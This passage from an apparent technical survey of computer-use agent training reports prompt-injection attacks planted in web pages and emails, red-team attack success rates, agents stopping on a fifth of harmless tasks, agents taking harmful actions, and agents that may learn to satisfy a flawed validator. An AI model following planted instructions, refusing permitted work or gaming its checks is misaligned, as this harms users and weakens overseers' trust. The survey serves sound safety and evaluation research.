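Kang and colleagues measured the effect of training only on task completion. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on successful trajectories, then added two kinds of safety example. In one, the agent notices a hazard, avoids it and still finishes the task. In the other, it refuses because the request is harmful or there is no safe way to complete the task.

They tested the results on OS-BLIND, which *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026) introduced. Its instructions are all harmless, but following them can cause harm. For example, the user may ask the agent to forward a document that contains confidential passwords. "Harm avoided" in the table is the share of attempts that didn't end in the harmful result.

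| Fine-tuning data | OSWorld tasks completed (%) | Harm avoided on OS-BLIND (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Successful trajectories only | 49.0 | 6.7 |
| With safe detours | 53.2 | 13.0 |
| With refusals | 48.5 | 67.7 |
| With more refusals | 43.2 | 66.7 |
| With safe detours and refusals | 49.7 | 66.3 |

Only 81 of the 2,740 trajectories in the full dataset are refusals, yet they account for most of the improvement. The agent evidently didn't learn to refuse everything, since its OSWorld score barely changed. But OS-BLIND scores a safe detour, a refusal and an accidental failure the same, so 66.3% isn't the share of tasks the agent completed safely. Replacing the detours with more refusals lowered the OSWorld score by 6.5 points without preventing more harm.

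Kang and colleagues then ran reinforcement learning on ordinary tasks, rewarding only completion, so the run didn't test the combined reward they had defined. The OSWorld score rose to 54.2%, while harm avoided fell slightly, to 64.3%. This suggests that a limited amount of completion training leaves most of the learned caution in place, though a longer run might reduce it further.

Openly harmful requests are easier to refuse. Every Fara-1.5 model refused all 111 tasks in WebTailBench-Refusals, Microsoft's own test. But the team had made training examples by rewriting harmful tasks from that benchmark, so the perfect score is weak evidence of how the models handle new kinds of harmful request. The score also doesn't measure how often they refuse harmless requests.

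### Prompt injection

In a prompt injection, someone other than the user places instructions in screen content to get an agent to follow them. In the flight task, a web page might contain an instruction to buy a service that the user never requested. The agent receives this text in the same screenshot as the prices it needs. It can't ignore all written requests, because a user may ask it to "do what Anna asks in her email". It has to work out which text the user has authorized it to follow, and treat the rest as information.

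Adversarial training gives the agent practice with such content. The developer plants instructions in ordinary tasks and rewards the agent for completing the user's task without following them. In an idealised form, training chooses the weights θ that do best against the most damaging attack a:

max over θ of min over a of E[R_task × R_safe]

Developers can't cover every possible attack, so they use a collection of known ones or train a second model to find new ones. Kang and colleagues took the first approach for their safe detours, planting five kinds of hazard, including deceptive pop-ups and false instructions in documents. They kept 460 trajectories in which the agent recognised the hazard and finished the task. An agent trained on a fixed collection may learn to recognise familiar attacks but remain vulnerable to new ones.

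OpenAI trained an attacker model, GPT-Red, by rewarding it for finding weaknesses. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks, in which the user's own message tries to override the developer's rules. Instructions hidden in material such as emails and web pages succeeded 3.77% of the time. These tests cover agents in general, not only those that operate a screen. If an attacker made 20 independent attempts at a 3.77% success rate, the chance of at least one success would be 54%.

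RedTeamCUA tests computer-use agents on tasks that combine websites with a desktop. *Qwen-CUA* reports the share of attacks that succeeded on each of the benchmark's three platforms and the share of user tasks completed.

| Model | ownCloud attacks (%) | Rocket.Chat attacks (%) | Reddit attacks (%) | All attacks (%) | User tasks completed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7 | 50.3 | 24.7 | 34.7 | 36.6 | 70.5 |
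| Qwen-CUA | 27.1 | 7.6 | 14.6 | 16.4 | 74.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 37.2 | 4.2 | 5.6 | 15.6 | 75.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.7 | 0.0 | 1.4 | 0.7 | 80.7 |

Qwen-CUA completed more user tasks than Qwen3.7, so doing less work doesn't explain the fall from 36.6% to 16.4%. The main text doesn't trace the improvement to any part of the training. Practice with simulated users might have helped the agent distinguish the user's wishes from other text, or better planning might have kept it on the original task. Removing one kind of training data at a time would test these explanations. On Rocket.Chat, Qwen-CUA completed only 32.6% of the user tasks, so its low figure there may partly reflect an inability to carry out the attacks.

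*RedTeamCUA* (2025) measures attempts and successes separately for this reason. Agents tried to follow planted instructions more often than they succeeded, with attempt rates as high as 92.5%. In its most realistic setting, attacks succeeded 83% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 and 50% against Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's defences may have improved a lot by Opus 4.8, but different teams ran the tests, so the difference in results isn't a reliable measure of progress.

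### Too many questions or too few

A question is worth asking when the expected cost of a mistake exceeds the cost of interrupting the user:

p × L > c

Here p is the chance that the agent's choice is wrong, L is the loss if it is, and c is the cost of the interruption. If the agent is 90% sure of the travel date and a wrong ticket would cost €200, guessing costs €20 on average, so it should ask. If it has no idea which seat the user prefers but a wrong choice would cost only 50 cents, it should pick one. In *Are We There Yet?* (2026), blind participants especially wanted agents to check with them before hard-to-undo actions, such as deleting content or changing settings. But if an agent asks constantly, users may start to approve its requests without reading them.

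Measuring an agent's caution requires detecting harm reliably. The OS-Harm benchmark has 50 tasks each for deliberate misuse, prompt injection and the agent's own harmful mistakes, and a language model judges the attempts. *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge that Reads the World* (2026) reports a reproduction in which the judge, GPT-4.1, detected only 39 of the 61 attempts that people had labelled unsafe. Harm rates measured with this judge could therefore be much too low.

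*SEAM* (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by reading the outcome from server logs. In one task, the agent must book a spa session for a client. One page shows that the session is in a 40 °C hot tub, and another that the client is pregnant and should avoid water above 38 °C. Neither page is alarming alone. A harmless version of the task is identical except that the water is at 32 °C. The test involves no prompt injection, but it measures both kinds of error, as these selected results show.

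| Model and setting | Carried out the harmful action (%) | Completed the harmless version (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, low effort | 0.0 | 78.4 |
| Claude Opus 5, no thinking | 0.7 | 65.5 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, low effort | 3.6 | 83.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash-1017, high effort | 17.5 | 93.0 |
| Qwen3.8-Max, high effort | 47.3 | 95.3 |
| OpenCUA-32B | 82.2 | 98.7 |

Claude Opus 5.5 caused no harm but stopped without completing about a fifth of the harmless tasks. A real user might have resolved some of those stops with a short reply. At high effort, GPT-6.1 Sol caused harm in 0.2% of attempts, a rate that was low mostly because it kept going until it ran out of steps. OpenCUA-32B, which was trained specifically for computer use, took the harmful action 71.6% of the time even when the user's instruction stated the danger.

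A general reminder to check the screen for anything unsafe before acting helps a little. It reduced DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's rate of harmful actions from 77.6% to 55.5% with thinking turned off, but completion of harmless tasks also fell by 5.4 points.

Zhou and colleagues also paused this model just before the final click and asked it whether to go ahead. This reduced harmful confirmations by only 5.3 points without thinking and 11.5 points with thinking. The drop was 17 to 27 points when the relevant fact was in the booking site's own record, which the agent had in view. When the agent had read the fact in an email several screens earlier, it rarely said to stop. A person approving the booking could make the same mistake if the request reads only "Confirm spa session?", so the agent also has to learn to include the water temperature and the medical advice in its request.

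## Repeated training rounds and what each stage adds

Most developers of large computer-use agents run the training stages more than once. A trained agent can complete tasks that its predecessor couldn't, and its failures show what the data lacks. Developers use these successes and failures to improve the data, then train again.

### Sorting an agent's own attempts

The *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* calls this loop a data flywheel. In each cycle, ByteDance trains the model with continual pre-training, supervised fine-tuning and RL. The resulting agent attempts new tasks, sometimes with an annotator correcting it at each step. A validation function V then labels every new trajectory s as good (1) or not (0). The good ones join the fine-tuning data and the others join the pre-training data:

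next SFT data = current SFT data + new trajectories with V(s) = 1

next pre-training data = current pre-training data + new trajectories with V(s) = 0

If the agent tries to export a document 100 times and succeeds 60 times, the 60 successes become examples to imitate. The 40 failures go into pre-training, where they can still teach the model what an export window looks like and what each click changes. But the next-token loss also trains the model to predict the agent's mistakes. ByteDance limits this effect by keeping agent data to a small fraction of the pre-training mix, and the later stages train on better examples. ByteDance doesn't report a run that discarded the failures, so we can't tell whether reusing them helps.

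ByteDance also reports that the share of good trajectories rises from one cycle to the next. This could happen because the agent is improving or because it is getting better at satisfying a flawed validator.

### Building the next round around failures

The loop in *Qwen-CUA* begins with the requests the current model can't complete and the kinds of software it handles badly. Stronger teacher models try the failed requests, people record new trajectories, and the team collects more data for the weak areas. The team then filters the data and trains a fresh model on the new mixture.

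Every fine-tuning run starts from the same checkpoint, saved before the model became an agent. Any damage an earlier run did to the weights therefore doesn't carry over, unless its effects are in the training data, but each run has to relearn everything the previous agent could do. The team calls this a "mid-training" checkpoint, so it may already include training on screens that the results don't list as a separate stage.

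The team also repeats its eight-attempt test of the RL tasks with each new model, so tasks that were too hard in one round can enter the next, and tasks the agent has mastered drop out.

Xiaomi's SeerRay Team, which trains agents for phones, argues in the *Xiaomi-GUI-0 Technical Report* (2026) that sorting trajectories by quality leaves too few examples of recovery from mistakes, because clean successes contain no mistakes and failures rarely contain a recovery. The team's training loop produces the missing examples in two ways.

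For the first kind, a human annotator replays a failed attempt, finds the first important mistake, and supplies the right action and a short explanation. Later mistakes usually follow from the first, so the annotator doesn't correct them. If an agent opens the wrong product page and then adds that product to the basket, the annotator corrects only the tap that opened the page.

A teacher model makes the second kind by scoring every action while the agent works. After several low scores in a row, the teacher takes over for a limited number of steps, gets the task back on course and returns control. For example, if the agent taps an advertisement and keeps scrolling through it in search of a product, the teacher might go back to the search results and open the right product, and the agent would then continue. The record contains the mistake, the teacher's reasons for the low scores and a working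 recovery. ByteDance's annotators also correct the agent during an attempt, but Xiaomi's teacher can do this without a person watching each step.

The teacher can also make mistakes. If it gives low scores to an unusual route that would have worked, it replaces that route with a common one. And because it waits for several low scores before intervening, it acts too late when a single tap sends a message to the wrong person.

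### Narrower data and repeated mistakes

Keeping only successful attempts favours tasks the agent already does well, and a training loop repeats this bias in every round. Suppose the agent completes 80% of spreadsheet tasks and 10% of image-editing tasks. A thousand attempts at each produce 800 spreadsheet examples and 100 image-editing examples, so training on all of them gives the agent eight times as much practice with spreadsheets. Qwen's targeted collection counteracts this, but only where a teacher or a person can complete the task. If neither can, the task drops out of both the fine-tuning and the RL data.

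Errors in the validator can also become permanent. Suppose an agent exports a file correctly in 30% of attempts and saves it to the wrong folder in 10%. The judge sees a success message in both cases and accepts them. If the next model imitates the accepted attempts perfectly, the results change like this:

| Round | Correct (%) | Wrong folder, accepted (%) | Rejected (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 30 | 10 | 60 |
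| Second | 75 | 25 | 0 |
| Third | 75 | 25 | 0 |

The agent has improved a lot, but it now uses the wrong folder in 25% of attempts, up from 10%. The judge accepts everything, so further rounds can't correct the mistake. ByteDance's flywheel adds to its datasets and has no step for removing old examples, so it keeps its original human recordings but also any bad trajectories that got in early.

Better filters slow this process. For part of its data, Xiaomi has a judge model split each request into smaller tasks and check them one at a time. On 320 trajectories, the model's verdicts agreed with people's 94% of the time. The other 6% matter more over repeated rounds than in a single round, particularly if they are mostly the same kind of mistake.

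### Combining specialists by averaging their weights

ByteDance wanted one agent that could research questions in a browser, operate websites, play games and use tools such as a terminal. It considered RL on everything at once too unstable and too expensive, because the tasks differ so much in length and in the actions they need. It instead started several RL runs from the same fine-tuned model and averaged the resulting weights:

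θ_merged = Σ αₖθₖ, where every αₖ ≥ 0 and Σ αₖ = 1

Here θₖ stands for the weights of specialist k, and αₖ is its share in the average. Because the shares add up to 1 and all the specialists started from θ_SFT, the formula can also be written as

θ_merged = θ_SFT + Σ αₖ(θₖ − θ_SFT)

The merged model therefore receives a fraction of each specialist's change. Suppose one weight starts at 0.50, and training moves it to 0.58 in the browser specialist and 0.46 in the game specialist. Averaging the two equally gives 0.52, because the changes partly cancel.

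Averaging the weights of two unrelated networks usually produces a network that performs badly, because the two store similar skills in different weights. ByteDance relies on an earlier finding that models fine-tuned from the same checkpoint tend to remain connected, meaning that performance stays good along the straight line between their weights.

According to the *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report*, the merged model did almost as well as the best specialist in each area on tasks that combined several skills. The report gives no scores for this and doesn't explain how ByteDance chose the shares.

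ByteDance also tried joint training on a smaller problem. One agent learned to answer research questions both by using only the screen and by also using tools, while other agents learned only one of these methods. All of them trained with the same total batch size, so the joint agent had about half as much practice with each method. It still beat the screen-only agent when both could use only the screen.

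ByteDance concludes that merging is cheaper and that joint training transfers more between skills. The conclusion about cost is convincing, but the one about transfer is less so, because the experiment compared joint training with separate training, not with merging. It also used only one kind of task, which is much easier to train jointly than a mixture of websites and games. For UI-Venus-2, Ant Group instead used its specialists as teachers for a final model. Comparing all three methods from the same starting model would be more informative than any of these results alone.

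### Scores before and after each stage

The table lists the clearest before-and-after results from the systems in this and earlier sections. For pre-training, "before" is the score with fine-tuning alone, and "after" is the score with both pre-training and fine-tuning.

| Stage added | System | Test | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Mimo-VL-7B with WildGUI | AndroidWorld | 23.3 | 31.9 |
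| | vivo's BlueLM-GUI | vivo's phone tasks | 64.1 | 70.8 |
| Fine-tuning | vivo's BlueLM-GUI | vivo's phone tasks | 36.6 | 64.1 |
| | ComputerRL, 14 billion parameters | OSWorld | 15.2 | 31.9 |
| | CUA-Gym, smaller model | OSWorld-Verified | 54.5 | About 53 |
| RL | ComputerRL, first round | OSWorld | 31.9 | 42.0 |
| | CUA-Gym, smaller model | OSWorld-Verified | About 53 | 62.1 |
| | UI-TARS-2, final round | OSWorld | 43.0 | 47.5 |
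| | | AndroidWorld | 64.6 | 73.3 |
| | | Online-Mind2Web | 83.7 | 88.2 |
| | Qwen-CUA, final round | Qwen's validation tasks | 73.4 | 77.0 |

CUA-Gym reports gains of 7.6 points for its smaller model and 10.4 points for its larger one, which rose from 62.2% to 72.6%. Both figures compare the final agent with the base model, so they include the effect of a fine-tuning stage as well as RL. For that stage, which came before RL, Wang and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempt each task four times and kept 3,578 successful trajectories.

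For the smaller model, the fine-tuning warm-up doesn't seem to have raised the score. In the plot of the team's RL runs, the fine-tuned model starts at about 53%, slightly below the base model's 54.5%. The difference is only five or six tasks, which could easily be chance. By these figures, RL added about 9 points, more than the entire reported gain over the base model. The 53% is an estimate from a plot, and the largest runs used one random seed, but neither is likely to reverse the result.

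The warm-up may still have been necessary. It could have taught the model to format its actions correctly or to attempt more tasks sensibly, which would have given RL more successes to reinforce. A run without the warm-up would test this. The main results include no score for the larger model after fine-tuning alone, so its 10.4 points can't be divided between the two stages.

Fine-tuning helped much more in ComputerRL and at vivo, where the base models completed 15.2% and 36.6% of the tasks, most likely because they had much more to learn from demonstrations. CUA-Gym's base model could already operate a computer fairly well, so it had less to learn from another 3,578 examples.

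The evidence for pre-training comes from the two earlier studies in the table, since there are no reported runs without it for the four systems in this section. There is even less evidence about grounding data. Xiaomi included 4.4 million grounding examples in fine-tuning but gives no result without them. In the closest test, vivo removed much of the screen-understanding data from pre-training and the success rate didn't fall, but vivo also changed the mix of trajectories.

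### What the final RL score leaves out

When training rounds are repeated, the score before the last RL run already includes gains from earlier ones. UI-TARS-2's fine-tuned model had learned from trajectories that earlier RL models produced. Its 4.5-point gain on OSWorld is therefore the effect of one more RL run, and the effect of using RL throughout development may be larger. The same applies to the 3.6 points Qwen-CUA gained in its final run.

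UI-TARS-2's predecessor, UI-TARS-1.5, gives another point of comparison.

| Model | OSWorld (%) | AndroidWorld (%) | Online-Mind2Web (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-1.5, finished | 42.5 | 64.2 | 75.8 |
| UI-TARS-2, before its last RL run | 43.0 | 64.6 | 83.7 |
| UI-TARS-2, finished | 47.5 | 73.3 | 88.2 |

On OSWorld and AndroidWorld, almost all of the improvement over the predecessor came in the last RL run. On Online-Mind2Web, which has 300 tasks on real websites, about two thirds of it came before that run. The new base model and the new data were still useful for desktops and phones, because the predecessor in the first row is a finished agent, and the earlier stages had to bring the new model up to its level before RL could take it further.

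The *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* also mixes relative and percentage-point gains. The OSWorld improvement of nearly 10.5% is relative to the starting score, but the AndroidWorld improvement of over 8.7% is in percentage points. The relative gain on AndroidWorld was 13.5%.

### Transfer to tasks outside the training set

Most of the RL tasks that trained UI-TARS-2 to operate screens took place in a browser, but the agent also improved on desktops and phones. Comparing the gains in points understates the effect on browser tasks, where there was less room to improve. RL removed 28% of the failures on Online-Mind2Web (browser), 25% on AndroidWorld (phone) and 8% on OSWorld (desktop). Browser skills evidently helped much more on phones than in desktop programs.

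CUA-Gym trained its agents on both desktop programs and mock web applications. It also tested them on WebArena, whose imitation websites didn't appear in training.

| Model | OSWorld-Verified, base → trained (%) | WebArena, base → trained (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller | 54.5 → 62.1 | 40.8 → 44.5 |
| Larger | 62.2 → 72.6 | 54.0 → 56.0 |

The gains on WebArena are about half as large as those on OSWorld-Verified for the smaller model and a fifth as large for the larger one. Wang and colleagues take the WebArena gains as evidence that practice on mock applications teaches general browser skills. That is reasonable, but the difference also suggests that part of the improvement on OSWorld-Verified came from practice with particular programs. The smaller model improved most on spreadsheets, tasks across several applications and the code editor VS Code, all of which are included in CUA-Gym's training.

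Limited transfer is clearer on phones. Xiaomi's RealMobile benchmark tests agents on 100 tasks in 14 commercial apps, using physical phones and real accounts. The open model UI-Venus-1.5-30B completes 77.6% of AndroidWorld tasks but only 21.0% of RealMobile tasks, while Xiaomi-GUI-0 completes 78.9% and 72.0%. Xiaomi attributes the difference to training on real devices.

Familiarity with the apps could explain part of it. Xiaomi wrote the test and trained its agent on the 100 most-used commercial phone apps, which probably include most of those in the test. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 85.0% without Xiaomi's training loop, so that loop isn't the only way to do well on real phones.

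### Failures that remain

The *Xiaomi-GUI-0 Technical Report* divides RealMobile's tasks by the ability they require. Xiaomi-GUI-0 completes all 10 tasks that need only basic operations and 80.5% of those that need complex planning. It does worst on the 16 tasks that test safety and reflection, completing 43.8%. Some of these involve a costly or irreversible action, such as deleting an account, and others are impossible, such as planning a cycling route from Beijing to New York. Gemini 3.1 Pro also does worst on these tasks, completing 62.5%.

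Xiaomi's loop is meant to improve reflection, but it mostly teaches the agent to recover from its own mistakes. An agent that can leave a wrong page may still not recognise when a task is impossible. More examples of impossible requests might help more than further corrections of wrong taps.

The Qwen team found other weaknesses when it used its agent in an internal browser extension, including trouble with unfamiliar layouts, websites that changed during a task, and recovery from failed actions. The team doesn't report how often each problem occurred, so it's unclear which a further training round should address first.

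UI-TARS-2's average score on 15 games rose from 44% to 60% of the human level during RL, but progress on several games levelled off. ByteDance suspects that the base model's reasoning limits further gains on those games. If so, more rounds of the same training would add little until the base model improves.

### Why rankings can't isolate a stage

Two agents from different developers rarely differ in only one stage of training. CUA-Gym's smaller model scores 62.1% after its training, and the larger base model scores 62.2% without that training. Someone who compared these scores without knowing the models' starting points might conclude that CUA-Gym's training has no effect.

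Test conditions can also change a score as much as a training stage does. In each row below, the model received no further training.

| Model | Change in conditions | Test | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-2 | Allowed to use tools as well as the screen | BrowseComp, English research questions | 7.0 → 29.6 |
| UI-TARS-2 | Weights compressed to 4 bits for speed | OSWorld | 47.5 → 44.4 |
| Qwen-CUA | Allowed to use terminal commands | MyPCBench, tasks on a personal computer | 58.7 → 55.1 |
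| Claude Opus 4.8 | About 3,600 → 21,800 output tokens per task | OSWorld-Verified | 80.0 → 83.3 |

Compressing UI-TARS-2 lowered its score by 3.1 points, about two thirds of what its final RL run had added on the same benchmark. Tools can help or hurt, depending on whether the agent has learned when to use them. When Qwen-CUA could use terminal commands, it needed fewer turns but completed less of the work. The Qwen team thinks it often switched between terminal commands and the graphical interface at the wrong time.

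Giving models the same step limit doesn't make the conditions equal either. On OSWorld 2.0, Qwen-CUA averages 218.9 turns per task, while GPT-5.5, which can perform several actions in one turn, averages 83.5. A limit of 100 turns would therefore restrict Qwen-CUA much more.

To measure what a stage adds, a developer would have to train the same base model with and without it, keep the tools and limits fixed, and repeat each run. The comparison should also account for cost. RL for CUA-Gym's smaller model took about 23,000 GPU-hours, and the same budget might have paid for far more than 3,578 demonstrations.

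Even in a careful experiment, how much each stage adds would vary between systems, because the stages depend on each other. For example, pre-training on WildGUI helped Mimo-VL-7B only when fine-tuning followed.
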